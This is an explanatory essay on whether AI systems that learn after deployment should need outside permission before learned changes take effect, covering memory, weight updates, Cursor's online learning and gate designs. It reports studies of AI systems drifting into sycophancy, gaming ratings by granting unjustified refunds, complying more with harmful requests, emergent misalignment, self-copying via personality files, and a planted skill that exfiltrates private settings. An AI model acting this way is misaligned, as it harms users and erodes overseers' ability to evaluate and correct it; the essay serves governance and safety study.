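# Should AI systems need permission to learn after deployment?

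## What learning after deployment is and what permission to learn would mean

Learning after deployment is any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its experience in use. A chatbot that saves notes about a customer and rereads them a week later learns in this sense, and so would a model that rewrote part of itself after every conversation. Note-taking is now common. Models that rewrite themselves barely exist outside research, but several groups are working on them. The note-taking chatbot already raises the question of whether a system that can change itself should need somebody else's permission before a change takes effect, and self-rewriting models raise it more sharply.

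The question arises because developers build and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on the assumption that the models won't change after deployment. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this sequence with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developer trains CodeBot on code repositories up to a cutoff date, which sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs. The developer then freezes the weights, and evaluators test, for example, whether the model will write malware and whether it writes secure code by default. After that, the developer releases it. While programmers use CodeBot over the following months, the developer collects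 feedback, trains and tests a second version, and then replaces the first version with it.

Providers replace frozen models fairly often. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of these models, puts the interval between central updates at a few weeks to months. Outsiders may not notice an update, since providers disclose little about the timing. But training and use never overlap, so the results of a test apply to the model people use. The CodeBot that a government institute examines in March is the same one a programmer uses in April, unless the developer has released a new version in between.

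Without the freeze, CodeBot's weights change while the product is running, each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By the sixth month the weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested, so the evaluation is no longer valid, according to the essay. Learning after deployment is still attractive, because a frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about a library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake that a team has already corrected a hundred times.

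### Where the change sits, and who can look at it

Experience can change parts of an AI system other than its weights. The 2026 preprint *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in a Cambridge-led group, classifies systems by which part changes.

The lowest level on their scale is a frozen system, which carries nothing over from one query to the next. Every user always gets the same system, so the results of examining it once apply to all of them.

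The next level is learning within a session. A programmer tells CodeBot to stop using a deprecated function, and it complies for the rest of the conversation because the instruction is still in its context window, the text the model can take in at once. When the session ends, the instruction is gone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which studies how models might learn from users' replies, starts from this problem. A model can infer from a complaint how to do better, but the improvement disappears along with the complaint. The user can easily inspect what the model has been told by scrolling up. Nothing lasts beyond the session, so this level falls just short of learning after deployment, although the distinction is less clear when a coding session runs for days.

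Stored memory is text or data that a system saves outside its weights and reads again in later sessions. CodeBot might save a note that one team skips the security checks on urgent fixes, and act on the note next month. Pacchiardi and colleagues put chatbot memory at this level, along with "agent skills" (saved instructions for doing a task) and document stores that a model searches before it answers. Anyone with access to the store can read the note and delete it. Depending on who runs the system, that may be the user, the employer or the provider. But you can't always predict from a note what the model will do with it.

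At the last level, the weights change, and the effect carries into every later session. Nobody can open the weights and find the sentence about security checks. The people who hold the weights can compare two versions number by number and test how each behaves, but if a harmful pattern has got in, no one knows how to remove it reliably, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out. They can return to an earlier version, if they kept one, but they lose whatever else the system has learned since. It is also unsettled who will hold the weights. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks whether individualised models will stay on AI companies' servers or move to users' own machines, where the developer may see nothing.

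Pacchiardi and colleagues' framework covers the whole scale. They write *z* for the internal state of a system, which may include the conversation so far, the stored memories and the weights. The system's answer to a question *x* is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution depends only on the question. In a learning system, the same question can have a different distribution in a later session. Two identical copies of CodeBot will start to differ as soon as they work for different teams, unless the developer pools their experience into one shared model, which the framework also allows.

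A frozen model can therefore be part of a system that learns. The literature is inconsistent about whether memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin essay says memory is not continual learning, because the weights don't change. The Cambridge-led preprint counts memory as one of its levels, and Fazl Barez, who wrote the essay, is also a co-author of the preprint. I think the broader usage is better for deciding about permission, because a stored note can change what CodeBot does to a codebase just as a new weight can. But notes are far easier to undo than changes to weights, and the essay's narrower usage preserves that distinction.

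Changing a model's weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before, often suddenly. This can affect safety training too, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

### Capability, permission and authority

Arguments about self-changing systems often confuse what a system can do with what someone has allowed it to do. Learning capability is a system's technical ability to change itself from experience. Permission to learn is authorization, from someone other than the system, for a learned change to take effect. Authority is the set of actions someone has allowed the system to take, regardless of what it can do.

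CodeBot could have the capability to learn, permission to learn, or authority to act without having the other two. Suppose its developer builds the machinery for updating weights from corrections but keeps the new weights on a server, where they never reach a user, and lets the assistant do nothing except print suggestions in a side panel. That CodeBot can learn, but it has no permission to use the results and almost no authority. Now suppose a bank signs a form that lets CodeBot learn from the bank's code, but the version it bought is frozen and keeps no memory. That CodeBot has permission to learn but no way to do it. If the bank instead lets the same frozen version merge code into its live systems and run commands on its servers, CodeBot has a great deal of authority but still cannot learn.

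Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related distinction between a system's capabilities and its "affordances", the tools, permissions and integrations that enable it to act. Authority is narrower than affordances. If an engineer leaves a database password in a configuration file, CodeBot has the means to open the database, but nobody has given it the authority to do so.

Under this definition, a system needs permission only to put a learned change into effect, so it may work out, test and propose an update without permission. The gate (the check that admits or refuses a learned change) stands between the proposal and the running product. A system that checks and approves its own update has not obtained permission, however good the check. Feedback is not permission either. A programmer who accepts a suggestion supplies evidence that it was good, but she has not agreed to a new set of weights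 and very likely does not know she is helping to produce one.

Learning can also change what an AI system can do with the permissions it already has. If CodeBot is allowed to run commands on a server and learns exploitation techniques from the security researchers who use it, it can do more with the same list of allowed actions.

### What deployed systems do now

Anthropic and several other laboratories offer forms of stored memory. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file.

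Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, wrote in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model whose weights update through everyday use. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint gave a similar account in October 2026, writing that developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it and that nothing it processes afterwards becomes part of it. No general-purpose exception had come to light by early December 2026, though one may exist. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, infers from Elon Musk's promise of weekly improvements that xAI's Grok was learning from use, but ordinary retraining can also produce weekly improvements, and the post offers no evidence to distinguish the two.

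The nearest thing in commercial use is a pair of coding models from Cursor. (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, after SpaceX bought the company in August.) One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. It handled over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described how it learns in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took an hour and a half to two hours. The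 resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks, and announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

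Cursor's practice counts as learning after deployment by the definition used here, because users' behaviour changes the weights and the change lasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues would probably leave it out, because they exclude new versions that a provider releases. Cursor still follows the old sequence, but so fast that the weights stay frozen for only a few hours at a time. The learned changes must pass the company's tests before they reach users, and the company decides what counts as a pass. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person looks at each version or release depends on the scores alone. Some form of permission therefore already exists in the industry, though at Cursor the developer grants it to itself.

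Research has gone further than products. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training material and instructions for training on it, and the training permanently changes its weights. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a compact summary of each user's preferences, updates it as new interactions arrive, and generates from it a small set of extra weights that personalises the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, November 2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with no training step.

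In that last experiment, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Eight reported sessions under the main protocol with outside checking produced three submissions, the best of which raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication. Because every session began again from the original weights, the experiment is evidence that a model can learn this way, but not yet that the learning accumulates.

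Accumulating knowledge is the hard part. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote invented facts into models one at a time, tracked each through 20 to 100 later writes, and leaves open whether a model can build up a growing stock of knowledge this way. Repeating others' confidence about timing therefore looks premature. The Mint columnist thinks safety worries are probably all that keeps laboratories from shipping models that learn, but the research suggests that laboratories also don't yet know how to make such learning work well. Gradient Flow's newsletter piece *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* guesses that weight-level learning will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback, which fairly describes what Cursor was already doing.

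### The positions in dispute

One option is to require permission for learning, so that no learned change takes effect until someone outside the system approves it. According to The Rio Times, Fan, Liu and their co-authors want a person to approve every self-made model. A second option is to let systems learn freely but restrict their actions, with checks between the system and anything it could damage. A third is to rely on monitoring and repeated evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay raises the possibility of "continuous certification", in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time.

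Some people combine these positions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every step when it adapts often and separately for each user. They instead propose long controlled trials before release, to map the behaviours the system could develop, and monitors that run during use and forecast how its behaviour will change. But they also recommend limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, so that its behaviour does not become too hard to predict, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when the forecasts fail.

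## Deciding which changes need permission

Anyone who requires permission for learning must first decide which changes need it. The requirement could cover only changes to a system's weights, or it could also cover changes to its stored memory, its skills, the standing instructions in its prompt, the indexes it searches for documents, and the tools it can call.

A rule that covered only changes to weights would miss CodeBot's note about skipping security checks, along with many other changes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes a hospital that adapts a general model to write radiology reports. The hospital trains an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, on 5,000 of its own reports. It also connects the model to a library of clinical guidelines and writes a standing prompt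 that imposes a report template. Only the adapter involves weights, but a new guideline in the library could change the reports of every patient it applies to. People make these changes, but an agent that maintains its own library or rewrites its own prompt could make similar ones from experience, and a weights-only rule would not require anyone to review them.

A rule that required permission for every change would apply even to saving a user's preference. Suppose a retailer's chatbot saves one note a month about each of its million customers. At thirty seconds a note, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours a month, the work of about fifty full-time employees. Most of the notes would be about things like delivery times and preferred languages.

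### Gains made outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the wider case against looking only at the model, because improvements can also come from sources other than training, which it calls "non-model gains". Developers and regulators mostly assume that training determines what a model can do, so they concentrate on evaluating the model and adding safeguards before release. One source of non-model gains is extra computation at the time of use, which brought a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

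These gains came from engineers, so they are not examples of learning after deployment. But an agent that works out how to use a debugger and saves the procedure as a skill has in effect written some of the software around it. Goemans and colleagues list continual learning among the gains that may matter later and warn that someone could push a model into unsafe behaviour by feeding it poisoned data.

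The paper also considers the objection that the base model still limits what surrounding software can achieve. The best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and supervising a few developers is easier than supervising every company that builds on their models. The paper replies that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the upper limit stays the same, so regulators should add other controls alongside those on models.

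Even so, some systems may need less scrutiny than others. According to the paper, most products built on frontier models, such as customer-service agents, don't meaningfully advance what AI can do, and frontier safety practices probably wouldn't be feasible or useful for their providers. Whether a system advances AI capabilities is a sensible test for requiring the heaviest reviews, but a poor test of whether learning needs permission at all. A customer-service agent that learns to reject valid refund claims harms customers without becoming any more capable.

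### Tests for drawing the line

How long a change lasts is the most obvious test. Afdideh and colleagues classify 48 techniques for adapting trained models along six dimensions. One dimension, persistence, has eight categories. "Session-ephemeral" changes exist only in the text of a request or session. "Transient" changes alter the weights or internal activity while the model is answering, and then lapse. Three categories cover lasting changes that a developer can describe in advance: "scheduled permanent" (periodic retraining), "bounded cumulative" (learning a fixed list of new tasks one after another) and "version-persistent" (a prompt, library or memory that someone maintains outside the weights). An "ad hoc permanent" change, such as an emergency patch, lasts as long as scheduled retraining but is unplanned. "Unbounded cumulative" changes come from an endless stream of data, so nobody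 can list them in advance. "Pipeline-dependent" changes affect how developers prepare training data, and last as long as the training that uses the data.

These categories reflect how foreseeable a change is as well as how long it lasts, which is useful because a regulator can approve in advance only what somebody can describe in advance. They also separate a retrieved passage, which disappears after the answer, from the library it came from, which stays. But persistence alone can't determine which changes a rule should cover, because one customer's saved preference and the prompt that governs all of a company's conversations can both be version-persistent. Afdideh and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing changes and leave it to regulators to decide which ones need review.

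None of their six dimensions measures how many people a change affects. They use "scope" to mean how much of the model's structure changes. The number of people affected needs a separate test, particularly when several copies of a system share a memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a forum post from a series about language-model agents, gives an early example. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read the same instruction file while they work on a task, so an error in that file affects all of them.

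The post also raises the possibility that undesirable goals could spread through shared memory. It cites Alex Mallen's argument that the goal of long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because a system that has it has a motive to pass it on to later copies. This is still speculative for shared memory. In the cases observed so far, chatbots persuaded people to carry a persona from one conversation to another. The ordinary risk of copying a mistake is reason enough to treat shared changes more strictly. Reach also has to include the people a system's actions affect. For example, an assistant used by one bank employee may handle thousands of customers' accounts.

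Legibility is whether a person can read what the system has learned. When a system stores its learning as text, a filter can check what it retained, not just what it was shown. The post treats legibility as a matter of degree, and it doesn't line up exactly with the boundary between memory and weights. Researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes, while a memory could consist of stored neural activations that nobody can read directly. A rule that exempted "memory" would exempt those activations too. Even plain text is legible only in principle if there are a hundred thousand notes and nobody reads them.

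Whether somebody can undo a change depends partly on where it is stored. Afdideh and colleagues point out that an operator can unplug an adapter and leave the base model intact, but must restore a complete earlier copy to reverse a change spread through the whole model. Text is easy to delete but also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes agents that might reproduce themselves by copying the files that define their personality, without stealing any weights. Deleting the original files would leave those copies in place. Rolling back the system also doesn't recover money that an agent has paid out or correct a report that a doctor has already acted on.

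The remaining test is whether the total change has a limit. The forum post calls updates unbounded when the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined before release. Approving updates one at a time does not prevent this. Suppose an operator keeps 1,000 test questions and rejects any update that changes more than 2% of the answers. Thirty updates could each change 20 different answers and pass, after which 600 answers would differ from those the evaluators saw. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the share of answers on which versions *i* and *j* differ, then

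*d*(0, *n*) ≤ *d*(0, 1) + *d*(1, 2) + … + *d*(*n* − 1, *n*),

and in the worst case the two sides are equal. The operator therefore has to limit *d*(0, *n*), the distance from the tested version, as well as the size of each step. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by feeding a learning system harmful examples one by one, each too innocuous for a filter to catch.

Counting answers treats them all as equally important, which they aren't. Capping the size of an agent's memory doesn't limit its behaviour, since a single sentence telling it to approve every refund takes up hardly any space. The amount of computation used is also a weak measure. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computation used in the original training, but Afdideh and colleagues, citing Hacker and Holweg, object that someone can edit a high-stakes fact in a model's weights with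 very little computation.

Limits may also make AI systems less capable. The forum post predicts that bounded, legible learning will suffice for most work, but quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields would require continually changing the weights, if language models can do it at all. The post calls it somewhat unlikely that companies will release unbounded, opaque learners to the public, though competition from open-source versions could push them to. They might instead keep such systems for internal use and release tested snapshots. A rule that applied only from public release would not cover the internal versions.

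### What providers' changelogs record

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, the civil-society organisation The Future Society (2025) analysed 143 changelogs (providers' notes on their updates) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and mapped each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. Systemic risks concern harm that can spread widely because so many people and products depend on the same models.

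By this method, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, stronger capabilities or wider deployment, while 4.8% focused on safety and security. Compared with the original releases, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. So updates that providers presented as routine added up to substantial changes.

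The 61.1% is based on judgements about kinds of update, and doesn't measure the harm any of them did. It includes updates that only widened deployment. One of The Future Society's examples of an update that deserves a full assessment is the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones, which need not change how a model behaves. The percentages also don't fit the stated total, since 87 of 143 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The study may have counted something other than changelogs, but the article doesn't explain the difference or say whether independent reviewers agreed on the classifications. The figures are good evidence that consequential updates are common, but the exact share is uncertain.

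Even with better counting, changelogs would show only what a provider chose to announce, often in vague terms. Afdideh and colleagues give a made-up entry in which a medical model "was fine-tuned on recent hospital data" to improve performance and incorporate new guidelines. An auditor couldn't tell from this whether the base weights had changed, or whether the guidelines were in the weights or in a searchable library. A provider also can't announce a side effect it hasn't noticed. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. CNN reported that ChatGPT had told a user who described stopping their medication, "I am so proud of you". The provider's changelog also wouldn't normally include what an agent learns at a customer's premises and keeps in its notes and skills.

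The Future Society proposes matching the level of review to the kind of update. New capabilities, features or platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The principle is sound, but the categories depend heavily on what the provider intended. A change meant to make a model safer can also have side effects, and The Future Society acknowledges that a significant jump in capability could pass as a minor update.

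The proposal is also better suited to less frequent changes. The sample averages fewer than two changelogs per company per month. Cursor's five-hour training cycle could in principle produce about 140 versions of a model in a month, and a customer-service agent could save thousands of notes in a day. People can't debate the category of each update at that pace, so the operator has to sort changes by features that software can check.

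### Six changes to a customer-service agent

Suppose an online retailer has an agent that answers questions, arranges returns and can issue refunds of up to €50. A "free" change takes effect at once, with no separate record. A "logged" change also takes effect at once, but it is recorded so that an employee can inspect and reverse it. A change that requires permission takes effect only after someone approves it.

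| What the agent learns to do | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to one customer in Portuguese | Free | Only her conversations use the note, she can delete it, and it affects nothing except language |
| Give a new delivery deadline, which it has copied from the warehouse's page into the help index | Logged | The change reaches every customer, but an employee wrote the text and deleting the entry restores the old answer |
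| Remember that one customer has reported three damaged parcels | Logged | The note is readable and concerns one person, but it could make the agent treat her with suspicion |
| Refund any item under €30 without checking the order, using a skill it wrote for all conversations | Permission required | The retailer can delete the skill but can't easily recover the money |
| Agree with customers more often, by rewriting its own prompt after its ratings rose | Permission required | Anyone can read the new prompt, but its effect across thousands of conversations is hard to predict |
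| Answer in ways that earn higher ratings, through an adapter it trains every night | Permission required | The change reaches everyone, nobody can read it, and small nightly shifts can add up |

The refund skill needs permission even though each refund is within the agent's authority. An action check that enforces the €50 limit would allow them all. If an employee connects the agent to a new payment system, she expands what it can do, and the retailer should treat that as a decision about authority. If the agent then works out a new way to use the payment system and saves it for every conversation, that is a learned change and needs permission.

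How a change is classified depends on what the system is used for as well as how the change is made. Afdideh and colleagues note that the same retrieval system can have different regulatory consequences in customer support and in clinical decisions. A customer support system can reasonably copy a new delivery deadline into its index without prior approval if it logs the change. A clinician should approve a new drug dose before a hospital's system copies it into its index.

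Changes that each affect one customer can also lead to a change that affects all of them. The agent might save harmless notes about 500 customers and then infer from them that anyone who mentions a lawyer should get an immediate refund. The retailer should therefore require permission before information from an individual customer's record enters shared memory, a shared prompt or the weights.

The agent shouldn't classify its own changes, because it could then avoid needing permission by choosing the right label. Separate software can assign the category based on where the agent tries to write, whether that is a customer's record, the help index or the shared skills folder. Checking the location doesn't catch everything, since a free-text field for language preferences could also hold an instruction to ignore the refund limit. The retailer can prevent this by replacing the text field with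 a fixed list of languages.

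## Estimating the harm of learning without permission

A permission requirement slows a system's learning, so an operator will want to know what harm it prevents. Arguments for the requirement usually start with the point that evaluations become outdated when a system learns from its users, because it is no longer the system evaluators tested. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez compares this to licensing a car after a driving test and then letting it modify its own engine.

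He says the evaluation of a learning model has a half-life. Experts may establish, after long probing, that a model can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon. If the model keeps learning, any conversation could weaken that finding, and nobody knows how fast. More frequent testing only partly helps, because a model that learns from all its conversations also learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the monitors used on deployed systems have the same weakness. Developers calibrate them on the released version, so the monitors may flag things the system has since learned to do properly and miss failures that didn't exist at release.

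A permission gate directly addresses the problem of outdated evaluations, because someone examines every version before it reaches users. But an outdated evaluation does not necessarily mean that anyone has been harmed. CodeBot may well be better in its sixth month than it was when evaluators tested it. The value of a gate depends on how often learning makes a system worse, and on whether reviewers would notice the problem beforehand.

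### Learning to please

Barez's CodeBot refuses some requests, and some users push back by saying, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies people, it learns that giving in usually satisfies them, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

Something similar happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It began rolling the update back on 28 April, three days after the release. On 2 May, the company wrote that it believed the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

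The update had to pass a gate before release. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, asked expert testers to try the model and compared it with the old version on a small group of users. The scores were good and the users liked it. Some of the testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. A test for sycophancy, or a rule that testers' doubts block a release, would probably have stopped the update. Asking users couldn't have stopped it, because their approval was part of the cause. The case is therefore stronger evidence for a particular kind of gate than for gates in general.

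In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) produced the same fault by changing only an agent's stored memory, not its weights. They use "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. On average, seven leading models did what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the company, in 71.8% of cases. One medical agent, whose record favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models made such a mistake. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the figure measures how models respond to a misleading history, not how often real histories mislead.

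In a longer run, the agent built up its own history by serving simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which examines the same problem, attributes it to how such memories work. An agent saves its highly rated runs and later looks up those that resemble its current task, so an action that suited one set of conditions becomes a general strategy. A reviewer would have had little trouble rejecting the refund lesson after seeing it, but could easily have missed it by sampling the agent's notes once a month.

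### Learning from harmless work

An agent can get worse even without misleading ratings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The agents saved what they learned as text instead of updating their weights, and they could see this text when the researchers then gave them harmful requests. All seven models complied with more of the harmful requests than before, on all three sets of test tasks. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

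Longer prompts can distract a model, so the researchers checked for that effect. In a second set-up, where agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, GPT-4o scored 51% on the browser tasks. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, its score fell back to 38%.

This probably happens because notes on harmless tasks describe how to get things done and contain no refusals, since nothing called for one. Most of the cases that flipped from safe to unsafe came from routines such as opening a container and placing something in it, or from actions that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In the remaining cases, the notes had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the flips on the household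 tasks, depending on the model.

Those cases are also the closest these experiments come to CodeBot learning exploitation techniques from security researchers. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that code in a model's original training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that skills carry over between fields. But there is no direct evidence that a deployed system has acquired dangerous expertise through ordinary use.

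The damage Zhao and colleagues found also lasted. Compliance with harmful requests rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. Retrieving more notes at a time made the damage worse, although each note was harmless on its own. Reviewing notes one by one would therefore not have caught the problem, and a reviewer would have had to test the agent with its whole memory in place. Saving refusals as well limited the damage, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

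Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found a comparable effect on competence. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on hard maths problems, then showed it its own successes on easy problems, where it didn't need the tool. After five of these successes, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

Some of this harm might have happened without learning, since agents without memory also fail and rarely behave identically twice. To isolate the effect of learning, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents in pairs, as personal assistants to a fictional user with 89 files of email, calendars, finances and health records. One agent in each pair could revise its own instructions, memory procedures or tools as it worked, and the other could not. The learning agents tended to turn something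 convenient in one situation into a general rule. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if that option was switched on, when it should have hidden them by default.

Das and colleagues searched for safety tests that a learning agent would fail and its partner would pass. In their headline result, learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and their partners failed none. The zero is largely due to this selection, and the researchers caution that the runs they found may not be representative. It is fairer to compare the agents on every version of the tests that the search tried. Across those 3,435 attempts, learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their partners 833 times (24%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242. Some cases of each kind must be due to chance, but learning probably prevented some failures and caused others.

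### Changing the weights

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Models that had refused almost every harmful request then complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples picked at random did about as much damage as those whose training signal conflicted most or least with safety, so the damage didn't come from a few unlucky examples.

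To see what had happened inside the model, the group read off, after each layer *ℓ*, the score *z* that the model would give to each possible first word of its answer to a harmful request *x*. With *R* as a set of words that begin refusals and *C* as a set that begin compliant answers, they defined the margin

*m*(*ℓ*, *x*) = max over *t* in *R* of *z*(*ℓ*, *x*, *t*) − max over *t* in *C* of *z*(*ℓ*, *x*, *t*).

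A positive margin means that the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the safety-tuned model, the margin turned positive near the output. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin never turned positive. The harmless training suppressed the effects of the safety training more than it erased them, which fits with how easily they came back. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a stock refusal phrase could halve the rate of compliance.

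*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a milder version of the same loss in two small models trained on school maths problems. In both studies, a gate that only inspected the training data would have approved it, because nothing was wrong with the data. A gate that tested the new version with a hundred harmful requests would almost immediately have caught a collapse as large as the one Guo and colleagues measured.

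These were single rounds of training, and a learning system would go through many. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves repeatedly by inventing coding problems and learning from their attempts to solve them. All of them became less safe. Safety tests every ten steps in two 200-step runs showed a gradual decline. An agent that had trained itself in a similar way to operate a computer began carrying out harmful instructions it used to refuse, and stopped avoiding phishing sites. A later round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before it trained itself.

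That seems to conflict with the other experiment, where the damage was easy to repair. The two groups used different models and methods, so the difference may mean little. But Guo and colleagues also found that two techniques that limited the damage at 100 examples became less protective as training increased. If this holds generally, a system that learns for months could be harder to repair than one fine-tuned once.

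Narrow training can also damage behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a class, so the model had apparently generalised from the deception and not from the code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the finding to models that handle images, and gives an example in which later harmless training lowered a misalignment score from 95 to 55 without removing the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it talk more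 about goblins.

All of these were one-off training runs with data that somebody had chosen. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that deployment takes that choice away. A developer can remove examples known to generalise badly, but a system that learns on the job learns whatever the job rewards, much as people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time. This is plausible, but the analogy with employees doesn't measure the size of the effect. A gate should test behaviour beyond the task the system learned from, because a reviewer who tested the insecure-code model only on code would have missed the worst of what it had learned.

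### Planted and shared lessons

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an attacker who tries to corrupt the system. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new project, and the agent installs the same script without any further action by the attacker.

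Each of their 25 test sequences contained nine malicious tasks, nine related harmless ones and three final harmless tasks in a fresh session that kept only the agent's saved skills. They tried 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm recurred in the final tasks. The researchers then added software that checked each skill when the agent wrote it, removed unsafe steps, and ranked and retired skills according to how risky they proved in use. On one agent, this lowered the rate of harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%. This is the most direct evidence that a gate can help, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the check at writing from that of the controls at retrieval, which aren't a gate on learning.

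Agents do badly when left to judge such material for themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects and offered them to agents as possible new tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.3% of them. Even when explicitly told to consider safety first, it refused only 69%.

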